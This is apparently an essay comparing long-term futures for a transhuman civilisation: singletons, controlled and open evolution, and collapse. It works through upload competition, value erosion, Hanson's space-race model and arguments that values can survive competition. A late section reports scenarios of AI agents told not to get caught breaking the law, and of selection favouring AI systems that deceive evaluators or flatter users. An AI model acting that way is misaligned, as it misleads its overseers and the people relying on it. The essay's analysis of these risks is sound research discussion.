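# Singleton or Open Evolution: Comparing Long-Term Futures for a Transhuman Civilisation

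## The four futures and how they can be compared

A transhuman civilisation is one whose members have used technology to escape limits that all humans so far have lived under, such as ageing, a fixed level of intelligence and having only one body. Over thousands or millions of years, a single authority might direct its development, its members might be free to do as they like within enforced rules, or competition might shape it without anyone choosing the outcome. The civilisation might also collapse or die out. Philosophers and futurists disagree about which of these futures would be best and, separately, about what people alive today should work towards.

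Uploads are a concrete example of the problem. An upload is a mind that runs as software, created by scanning a brain. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) pointed out that an upload could reproduce almost instantly, since its copies would be fully grown, and that a population of uploads might double in days or less. If the population doubled every two days and had enough hardware, one upload would become about a billion in two months.

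Suppose a million uploads share a city. Most of them work for part of the day, see friends and play music, and they like their lives roughly as they are. One resident deletes her wish for leisure, finds that she now earns far more than her neighbours, and makes ten thousand copies of herself. The other residents have to decide whether anyone may limit what a person in the city becomes.

People who expected uploading had this argument in 2004 on SL4, a transhumanist mailing list. One participant wrote that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind (Bostrom's phrase for a mind that does nothing except work) might be among the first things he did after uploading. He complained that Bostrom's proposed remedies would penalise such future selves and waste a lot of problem-solving ability. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that this attitude was a reason to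 want a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single power at the top of the world order. His alternative was a process for working out humanity's common wishes, under which nobody could make such a change unless everyone it might affect understood and approved of the consequences. The lost efficiency did not trouble him because, once competition is no longer a threat, being slower only means that things take longer.

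The main question is whether editing one's own mind is a private act. It probably is when a single resident gives up music. If the edited mind can copy itself ten thousand times and compete with everyone else for work and hardware, the edit also affects how the others live. But a rule that requires everyone's approval does little unless somebody can enforce it, and whoever can enforce it holds a great deal of power.

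### Who sets the direction

In a *controlled singleton*, one power has the aims its makers chose and itself directs the main course of civilisation. This power, which could be a council or a machine, would decide what kinds of mind the city contains and what most of its hardware is for. "Controlled" means only that the makers got the aims they wanted, so a dictator whose machine faithfully carries out his wishes also has a controlled singleton.

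Under *controlled evolution*, residents can edit themselves, multiply and compete, but enforced rules stop selection from eliminating valued traits. For instance, the city might tax minds that have removed their capacity for leisure and subsidise those that have kept it.

*Open evolution* has the same variation and competition, but no power or agreement can set the direction of selection. The city may still have courts and police, but it has no way to decide which kinds of mind become common.

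Open evolution is close to what Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which fed more people per acre and so let farmers win territory, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and not every kind of competition leads to one. Firms compete for customers and politicians for votes in contests that people set up for a purpose, and such contests are compatible with controlled evolution. Open evolution is a mechanism, whereas an evolutionary future is a result, so open evolution could, with luck, lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway.

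Assadi lists three conditions that might each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. The third fits awkwardly into a fourfold scheme, because if every community could safely ignore its competitors, nobody would control the course of civilisation as a whole, but competition would not determine it either.

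*Collapse or extinction* covers two outcomes: the end of humanity, and the permanent loss of advanced civilisation while some people live on. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) treats them separately. It counts as human civilisation any civilisation that traces back to the present population, including one led by engineered beings. By that definition, human civilisation would survive the death of the last biological human if uploads carried on. If people recover from a collapse, it only postpones the choice among the other futures.

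A singleton whose makers have lost control of its aims is best thought of as one way an attempt to build a controlled singleton can go wrong, so it is not one of the four futures.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

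A singleton can take very different forms. Bostrom mentions a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, and an upload that has enhanced itself and taken over the world. He also allows for singletons without a ruler. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to accept the same basic values, and those values together with the people who hold them would then count as the agency. A moral code whose followers favour one another might also spread until the remaining outsiders find it in their interest to join. That code would be a singleton too if it were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society.

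The concept of a singleton is very broad. Bostrom defends this breadth because every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and species with this ability may develop quite differently from species without it. That seems right, but a dictatorship and a diffuse moral code, which can both count as singletons, have so little else in common that arguments about "singletons" in general often turn out to be about one particular kind.

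The definition of a singleton doesn't require tyranny or a uniform culture. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its policies. A machine in this role might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it. A resident of the upload city could go for centuries without encountering the authority, until she tried to do one of the few things it forbids. A mild singleton and a tyrannical one have the same power to defeat challengers but use it differently.

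Bostrom gives reasons on both sides. A singleton could end arms races and stop a scramble into space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared. It could keep one group from using a decisive technological lead against the rest, and it could alter the conditions of reproduction so that selection does not eliminate what people value. On the other side, a badly run state today faces neighbours who may overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. (A good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies inside itself to lessen this danger.)

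The *singleton hypothesis* is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question and thought it "more likely true than not". Much of his evidence is a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international institutions. He expected surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, but thought cryptography could obstruct the centralised kinds. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A trend towards fewer and larger powers could stop at two competing rivals, so the history gives the hypothesis only weak support. It also has no bearing on whether a singleton would be welcome, since Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

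### How much the top decides, and in what order

A singleton can exist under controlled evolution as well as in a controlled singleton, and the two futures differ in how much the central power decides. In the upload city, the authority could assign every processor and approve every edit, or it could only ban a handful of dangerous designs and collect a tax. There is no sharp line between these extremes, but a rough test is to ask what would explain the city's character a thousand years later. The city is a controlled singleton if the explanation is mostly the authority's plan, and a case of controlled evolution if it is mostly what residents tried and what succeeded under the rules.

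Bostrom argued in his 2004 essay that a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experimentation, because it could still step in later if a development turned malignant. A civilisation might therefore secure a singleton first and permit controlled evolution afterwards.

The order matters because competition can change what the competitors want. Assadi observes that a civilisation that chooses its future only after a long period of competition will choose with values that competition has already altered. If the hard-working copies make up nearly the whole city by the time it votes on limits, they will win the vote. Securing a singleton early avoids this problem but creates another danger. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, and a power that nobody can remove may never relax its control.

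### Three tests and one scale

The four futures can be compared on three criteria. The first is the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning an event or process that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The second is how much suffering the future would contain. A risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is called an s-risk, and it needs separate attention because a civilisation can survive and grow while being full of misery. Baum and colleagues note that ethical theories which stress suffering could even count humanity's survival and growth as bad if suffering grew with it. The third is loss of value, meaning how far the future falls short of what was possible, even if nobody living in it is dissatisfied.

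The three tests overlap, so anyone who added up their results would count some losses twice. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the loss that competitive pressure might cause. Assadi explains that such a loss could be an existential catastrophe even if the future remained better than nothing.

The four futures can be compared on a common scale. An empty universe, in which humanity has died out and left no successor of moral worth, scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. Futures worse than emptiness have negative values. The two fixed points come from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), which places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

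Gambles define the other values. A future is worth 0.6 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Values can also be negative. A future is worth −1 if a gamble with a 50% chance of that future and a 50% chance of the best feasible one is exactly as good as an empty universe.

Low scores are easy to misread because a future's score depends on the moral view used to judge it, and people who agree about every fact may still assign different scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, mostly without war or needless suffering. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, this utopia ranks below a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise, because the utopia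 stays within the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that such a view can seem fanatical. The same utopia could score far higher on a view that puts a low ceiling on how much good humanity can add.

Some moral views cannot be represented with numbers, because they treat certain pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. But the scale does not presuppose consequentialism, since someone can rank outcomes consistently and still believe that it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best one.

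### Expected value

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, offers a case with two outcomes. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that the future is worth 0.1 if it does. Extinction is worth 0, so the expected value is:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08

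*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, approximates the expected value of the future as the probability of survival multiplied by the quality of the future given survival. If the probability of survival is 0.8 and the quality is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising the quality to 1 and leaving the risk unchanged would give 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. The inputs are close to MacAskill's own opinions, and nobody has measured them.

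The approximation doesn't show how much quality varies between possible futures. MacAskill counts s-risks under quality, so an average quality of 0.1 might describe a set of uniformly mediocre futures, or a set of mostly splendid ones with a few that are much worse than an empty future. Many people would not be indifferent between these prospects, even though their expected value is the same, which is a good reason to keep a separate test for suffering.

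### Reaching a future and aiming at it

The value of trying to reach a future differs from the value of the future itself, because the attempt can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uploads believe a controlled singleton with good aims would be worth 0.8 and open evolution would be worth 0.3. If they could simply choose between the two, they should choose the singleton. But if an attempt to build it has an even chance of producing a permanent tyranny worth −0.4, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.2. That is less than the 0.3 they would expect from leaving evolution open, so they should not try. On these figures, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds about 58%.

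Bostrom wrote that even if a singleton were the only way to prevent ultimate catastrophe, what to promote now would be a separate question, because creating one could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Assadi gives the same warning about world government. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton would also have serious drawbacks and risks in some situations.

Good futures could be rare among all possible futures and still be probable. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island, where success depends on the island's size and distance and on how well the crew can navigate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. The probability of a good future likewise depends partly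 on whether anyone is trying to reach one, and how skilfully.

A civilisation could also aim for an intermediate state rather than a final destination. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to a particular vision of the ideal future. He proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that in such a state existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish and many futures would remain open. A lightly governing singleton might fit this description, as might a world without a singleton if it could keep its risks low by other means.

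## How open competition could remove what we value

Without a singleton, no authority could stop a world's inhabitants from turning, over generations, into beings that nobody wanted to create, even if nobody acts wickedly. The resident of the upload city who deleted her wish for leisure did not attack anyone, but her copies inherited both that change and her higher income. Unless something interferes, the other residents will either imitate her or become a shrinking share of the city's population.

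### When selection acts on minds

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, discusses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ in their traits, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits. None of the conditions requires genes or bodies, so software can meet them.

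Uploads would satisfy them more fully than animals do. They would differ because they come from different people and can edit themselves. Some would multiply faster than others because they earn more, need less hardware or simply like having copies. And a copy would resemble its original almost perfectly, down to skills that the original had spent years acquiring, whereas a surgeon's child has to learn surgery from the beginning. (Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits "Lamarckian", and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how it changes the speed of adaptation in AI systems.)

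Selection could even work on the changing states of a single person. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests saving an upload's state at regular intervals, finding its most productive state, and running a copy of it whenever a short task comes up. These copies would always be rested and never bored. Many of the gains it describes depend on deleting copies freely, so employers would presumably favour uploads who don't mind deletion.

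Small advantages compound. Let x be the share of the population that belongs to some type, f the number of copies that a member of this type leaves per generation (its fitness), and F the average fitness of everyone. The type's share in the next generation is then:

x′ = x × f / F

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses this formula for the effect of selection before any mutation. With only two types, the odds of one against the other are multiplied each generation by the ratio of their fitnesses. Suppose that workaholics leave 1% more copies than everybody else and start as 0.1% of the population. Their odds are 1 to 999, and to reach 99.9% they need odds of 999 to 1, an increase by a factor of 999², or about 998,000. The number of generations this takes is:

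ln(998,001) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390

At 25 years per generation, that many generations would take humans almost 35,000 years. Uploads that copied themselves once a day would get there in under four years, and those that copied themselves once an hour would take about two months. Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the number of generations matters, not the time elapsed. The change would be easy to miss at first, since workaholics would make up only 1% of the city after 230 generations but half of it after about 690. The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that nobody reacts.

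A more general formula, the Price equation, covers any trait. Let z be how much an individual has of something valuable, say the hours it spends at play. The average changes by:

change in average z = Cov(f/F, z) + average change between parent and offspring

If playful minds leave fewer copies, the covariance is negative and selection lowers the average love of play. In animals, the other term reflects random mutation. Uploads could edit their copies deliberately, so for them this term might be large. Residents who always restored the love of play in their copies could cancel the effect of selection, but those who removed it would speed the loss.

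Harris proves that average fitness need not rise among systems that design their own successors, because a system may design something less fit than itself. To guarantee that fitness approaches the highest reachable value, he has to assume that fitness has an upper bound and that every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Uploads can copy themselves exactly, so they would probably meet the second assumption, and his result therefore gives little reason to think the city would be safe from competition.

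### Bostrom's two dystopias

One might answer that evolution has done rather well so far. It began with microbes and produced animals with minds, and cultural and technological change then gave billions of people longer lives and more knowledge. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom uses the name "Panglossian", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the view that this record gives good reason to expect evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable.

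Only places where evolution produced observers contain anyone who can look at its record, so the record has an observation-selection problem. Suppose life died out early on all but one of every million planets where it began. Observers on the remaining planet would still look back on a long history of success, as people on Earth do. That history is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the process is. The objection is weaker against progress since humans appeared, because people would have been around to notice if the last ten thousand years had gone worse. Bostrom's other objection, that even a trend that had to happen may stop, applies to that period too.

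He then describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent things but eliminates what people care about.

The *mindless outsourcers* begin as ordinary uploads. Researchers learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic or handles language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so standard modules spread. An upload that hires a specialist module for its accounts no longer needs its own arithmetic. Later it hires modules to write its letters and eventually to make its decisions. Uploads that still do these things themselves earn less than the others. In the end, the economy may consist of modules trading services, and nothing in it may resemble a person or have experiences. Bostrom imagines a society with structures far more intricate than anything today, but with nobody whose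 welfare matters morally.

The argument depends on some large assumptions. Bostrom concedes that the most efficient arrangement might be to bundle abilities together into something like a human mind. Certain kinds of intelligence might also bring consciousness with them, whether or not anyone wants it. Nobody knows whether either is true. But human minds evolved under the constraints of human biology, so Bostrom argues that there is no good reason to be confident that the efficient design for a mind in the far future will be one that matters morally.

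The *all work and no fun* scenario requires much weaker assumptions. Workers stay conscious, but competition removes whatever doesn't increase output. People like music, jokes, friendship, sport and idle conversation because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and have children, or at least didn't reduce their chances too much. In the future, the activity that most improves fitness might be repetitive drudgery that raises some measure of output in the eighth decimal place. This could happen if leisure created even a slight competitive disadvantage and selection had enough generations to act on it.

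### Why the present may mislead

Bostrom argues that humanity is in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, because human desires took shape among hunter-gatherers and the world has since changed much faster than genes can. He uses this to explain why so many people take holidays and have only two children, even if selection favours the hard-working and the prolific. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Contraception has been common for only a few generations, which is too short a time for selection to make the desire for as many descendants as possible widespread. An upload with this desire could copy itself in an afternoon, and each copy would have the desire too.

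Fast copying could also lower income per head. Suppose, with invented figures, that the city's output doubles every 30 days and its population doubles every 7. After ten weeks, output is about five times as large, but the population is 1,024 times as large. Income per head has fallen by a factor of about 200, even though the economy has grown faster than any in history. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, speculates from past accelerations of growth that the world economy might one day double every two weeks. Even if the city's output grew that fast, its income per head would fall 32-fold in ten weeks.

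Wages would stop falling when an extra copy could no longer earn enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. At that point, a resident who played the piano for a tenth of her working day could not pay to keep running, whereas a pianist today just has less to spend. Even as average income fell, residents who own hardware and rent it out could become extremely rich, as landlords did in crowded farming societies.

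Assadi similarly thinks, though for different reasons, that today's tolerance of disadvantageous practices may be temporary. He grants that many such practices survive. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels although nuclear power is generally safer, which probably weakens their economies somewhat. But if a fixed stock of resources can produce only a limited amount of wealth, growth in wealth per person must eventually end, and population growth could then push people back to subsistence. Rapid technological change also protects inefficient institutions for now, because the conditions for success change before the best-adapted institutions can take over. If technology eventually stops improving, selection will have enough time to replace the inefficient ones.

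### Whether art and play would survive as signals

Some of the things people value may be useful because they are wasteful. A peacock's tail is a *costly signal*. A sickly bird can't grow a good one, so a good tail is believable evidence of health. On one theory, human art, humour and dancing developed partly as displays of intelligence and energy that are hard to fake. Uploads will still want to impress employers and allies, so perhaps competition will preserve activities such as music.

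Bostrom replies that better ways of proving one's qualities might replace display. An upload could let a trusted auditor inspect its code or test it in a simulation, which might take much less effort than learning the violin. He also doubts that the surviving displays would be worth having. People have signalled status by writing poetry, but also by destroying their own property and by fighting.

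The point about auditing is weaker than it looks, because a mind may be too complicated to inspect, its owner may have secrets to protect, and the auditor must somehow prove its own honesty. Public performance avoids some of these difficulties. But an upload can reproduce without a mate, so it doesn't face the pressure to attract mates that produced the peacock's tail. A business that needs music to win clients could also rent a module that composes beautifully but feels no enjoyment, so the art would survive without the pleasure of making it.

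A little experimental evidence suggests that the kind of competition matters. In simulations reported in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents running on language models attacked one another in 9–14% of their actions when competing to survive, even at moderate pressure. The attacks disappeared when every agent survived but only some could reproduce. The agents' behaviour came from a model already trained on human writing, and they may have acted as people in stories do, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to selection. The simulations also don't show whether the agents enjoyed competing to reproduce. Costly signals might preserve something valuable, but we shouldn't count on them to preserve the right things.

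### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic* agents for those that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. He distinguishes two senses in which competitors could beat these agents. The agents might die out, or they might survive, and even flourish, while their share of the world's resources shrinks towards zero.

A community can lose almost all of its share of total wealth while becoming much richer. Suppose that a eudaemonic community and its competitors start with equal wealth, which grows at 2% a year for the community and 3% for the competitors. After a thousand years, the community has about 0.006% of the total but is about 400 million times richer than it was, so its members might not think they had lost.

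Growth at these rates could not last for a thousand years with finite resources, and once total wealth stops growing, a shrinking share means shrinking wealth. The community's survival would then depend on keeping what it already had. It might live well indefinitely if it can defend itself or the law protects it, but if property rights fail and defence is expensive, its relative decline could be the first stage of dying out. Some writers argue that patient altruists need not fall behind at all.

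How much a shrinking share matters morally depends on the same disagreement that made the "common-sense utopia" hard to score. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a future in which only 0.006% of resources go to good lives loses nearly all the possible value, and is even worse if the competitors suffer. If there is a low ceiling on how much good is possible, the community may still reach it, which would preserve most of the value.

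### The race into space

A community that dislikes competition might leave and settle around another star. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what could happen if everyone is free to do so.

In Hanson's model, colonists travel in "seeds". A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and uses the resources there to build a colony, which then launches more seeds. Colonists choose which oases to settle, how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, how far and fast the seeds fly, and how well to armour them. Hanson doesn't assume that colonists are greedy or in a hurry, but he does assume that their values vary, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that an unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever arrives first, because property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds flying at a good fraction of the speed of light.

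Let x be the distance between one colony and the next and T the time between their landings, so that a lineage advances at an average speed of x/T. The expected number of seeds that one colony delivers to the next stop is:

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by launch, C is the amount of resources each seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip. A lineage with G below 1 dies out, while one with G above 1 could leave earlier or fly farther, still replace itself, and pull ahead. Eventually some lineage does this, so the colonists at the leading edge are those who move as fast as possible with G exactly equal to 1. On average, only one seed from each oasis then founds a new colony, however many the oasis launches.

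Selection in this model favours speed and whatever makes speed possible. If the danger per light year is constant, seeds that survive twice as far on average reduce the number needed for a trip to its square root, so a trip that requires a trillion ordinary seeds would require only a million of these. Colonists at the frontier would therefore put a great deal of their resources into armour and none into activities that don't help them spread, such as concerts.

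Spending resources on culture could slow a lineage's expansion. Suppose two lineages both travel ten light years at a time at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. One then spends 30 years at each star, and the other spends 40 because it gives some of its resources to music and schools. After 60,000 years, the first has advanced 12,000 light years and the second 10,000. The slower lineage can still make music, but others have already taken the best stars ahead of it.

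In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind the frontier keep their ancestors' preferences and rush to catch up, and few stay to build anything lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks mostly untouched. The colonists would use up the resources that support rapid growth but leave most starlight, which is slow to exploit. He notes that a wave of alien colonists like this could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left the quiet sky that astronomers see. The model also predicts a visible wall of fresh colonisation somewhere and a shortage of fast-growth resources nearby, so observations could in principle count against it.

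Hanson's 2008 version is less bleak. Selection acts only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, and those few could repopulate the surrounding region and make it "lively and full". Conquering a developed oasis would take more resources than it gained, so the settlers could keep what they had. Their character would be somewhat arbitrary, since the race would not have determined it. Eventually most of the colonised volume lies far behind the frontier, so conditions there matter a lot for the argument. He adds that even the frontier colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives, and says he is neither praising this future nor warning against it. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

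The model also requires many generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonisation, in which probes travel very long distances in a few generations and competitive pressure could lead to different strategies. A 1% advantage that takes 690 generations to win half a population compounds to only about 5% over five generations. But long-range colonisation isn't optimised for speed, so a faster coloniser that also sets out may reach the slow civilisation's targets first.

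### Farming as a precedent

These scenarios are speculative, but competition has changed the human way of life without anyone's consent at least once. As agriculture spread, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though it meant a worse diet and poorer health. Jared Diamond called the adoption of agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people could not agree across continents to remain foragers, and any band that refused to farm on its own would have lost its land to a band that farmed.

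The exceptions support his explanation. Some hunter-gatherers kept their way of life on remote islands that farmers could not reach, such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The sea gave them an extreme defensive advantage, which protected them without a world government until ships improved.

Farming has serious limits as a precedent for value erosion. Assadi offers the competitive account only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Farming also left human nature mostly unchanged. Early farmers were hungrier than foragers, but they could still fall in love and tell jokes, and their societies later produced writing and cathedrals. Competition among uploads, by contrast, could erode the capacity for love itself. Life under farming also improved eventually, and most people alive today are richer, healthier and more literate than nearly all their ancestors. A forager who foresaw all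 this might well have chosen agriculture, provided her own grandchildren were spared the early hardship.

That recovery depended on another technological revolution. If technology one day stops advancing, no later revolution will overturn whatever way of life competition has produced. A poor outcome could then be permanent, and its permanence would turn an unwelcome change into value erosion.

Assadi is concerned because being good and being competitive are different properties, so it would be strange if they were perfectly correlated. If the best futures are many times better than merely good ones, even a fairly strong correlation could leave most of the possible value unrealised. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between what is valuable and what multiplies could be positive or negative. The sign may well differ from one value to another, and could, for example, be positive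 for curiosity but not for leisure.

He also gives a way to put a minimum on the probability of an evolutionary future. One multiplies the probabilities that his three barriers (world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage) are missing, taking each on the assumption that the ones before it are missing too. With invented values of 50%, 60% and 70%, the result is:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

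The figure is conditional on humanity neither dying out nor losing control to AI beforehand. It also assumes that competition is certain to win if all three barriers are missing, and any doubt about this lowers the figure. The probability of value erosion is lower still, because some evolutionary futures would be good. But getting the number close to zero takes a good deal of confidence in at least one of the barriers.

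### Extending the argument to AI

Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI agents that companies and armies build, rather than to uploads. His theoretical argument rests on the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, regardless of what the agent intends or feels, as when a lion kills a rival's cubs.

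He imagines firms handing more decisions to AI agents because their rivals do, and no longer checking the agents' work after months without an error. Some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous firms tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser instruction have more options and will sometimes do better, so firms copy them more often. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

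Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat processes as more or less Darwinian. They argue that AI development is a marginal case because engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competing products, which leaves no clean lines of descent. They prefer to compare it to domestication, where ruthless competition can produce gentle dogs if the breeder keeps only the gentlest. Boudry does not dismiss the Darwinian worry, however. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish creatures, and thinks the better-known argument, that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to seek power, rests on more contested assumptions.

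The critics have a good case for now. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems is training, which adjusts a model step by step to do better on an objective that its developers set. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that people select AI for usefulness, which is likely to produce flattery rather than a desire to dominate.

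But flattery also shows a risk of domestication, because breeders get the traits they reward, which are not always the traits they want. Hendrycks observes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. In Harris's model, if humans decide which systems get computing power, and deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's success beyond its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. He suggests rewarding performance on objective tests instead of relying on human judgement. His model leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment of their designs to human behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in practice.

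*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages whose own reproduction is reduced by behaviour that benefits humans. In this model, mutual benefit alone is not enough for selection to favour such behaviour. Under some conditions, though, selection favours a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone. The paper also notes that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Mass copying of capable agents is therefore already possible, but in that case a company decided how many to run and what they should do. None of these works reports a population of AI systems that became more selfish through competition.

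Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision. The residents of the upload city already reproduce and compete with one another unsupervised. They own their earnings and decide for themselves when to make copies, and under open evolution nobody can direct their breeding. Domestication may be a good reply to Hendrycks, but it protects the city only if somebody takes on the breeder's job.

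## Reasons to expect value to survive open competition

The slower lineage in the colonisation race lost the best stars because it spent time at each one on music and schools. It could instead have expanded as fast as its rival and turned to music and schools once there were no stars left to claim. If the argument is right, people who value such things can keep them by postponing them until the race is over. Assadi traces the idea to Carl Shulman, who published it in 2012. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, developed it a year later.

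### Compete first, enjoy later

Shulman imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as they can. He thinks the Locusts have almost no advantage, because the Eudaimonians can also spread at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range.

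This plan would barely slow the Eudaimonians. A self-replicating probe has to carry software, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to produce welfare at the end, or to obey later messages from home, might add one part in a billion to that library. Since the probe's engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than its memory, Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and chance differences in the distances between stars would matter much more.

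Because the universe is expanding, most galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. Only those within some billions of light years are available, so selection doesn't have room to turn this tiny handicap into a large one. If the race had no end, then over a trillion trillion light years the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything.

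The Eudaimonians also have to match some of the Locusts' waste. If dismantling a solar system wins more territory, Shulman expects them to dismantle it, because they will end up with more resources for happy lives. As the reachable universe fills up, less is left to win, so they can cut back on waste long before the end. He points out that an even split of the universe without waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

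Christiano's version covers competition of every kind. In passages that Tomasik quotes, he argues that evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such. A person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a person who wants to fill it with copies of himself have the same reasons to stay alive, gather resources and fend off attackers. They behave differently only when they start using those resources to fill the universe.

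Ruthless and expansionist groups have often won in the past, which seems to be evidence against value surviving open competition. Christiano's explanation is that animals follow short-sighted drives rather than planning backwards from a distant goal, so the ones with a drive to multiply are the ones that multiply. People also can't pass their values on to their children precisely, and a charity that wants to grow has to hire staff with their own values. A mind that planned far ahead and copied its values exactly would have neither problem.

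Christiano goes further and argues that selection favours patience. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. One spends four-fifths of her income, so her wealth grows by 1% a year. The other spends a fifth of his, so his grows by 4%. After 300 years he is about 6,500 times richer than she is. If power accumulates in the same way, it will eventually belong to those who cared about the long run, and preferences about one's own near future will lose their influence. He expects the remaining preferences to roughly resemble the moral views people profess today.

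### What the plan requires

The Eudaimonians have to keep their goals unchanged through the race, they have to be able to keep what they claim, and the race has to end at some point.

Shulman responds to the first problem by arguing that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes accidental mutation far rarer than in animals. Bostrom agrees about copying errors but points out that minds also change by learning, growing up and acquiring new abilities. He suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload copies itself before a major change and gives the copy authority to reverse the change if the copy disapproves of the result.

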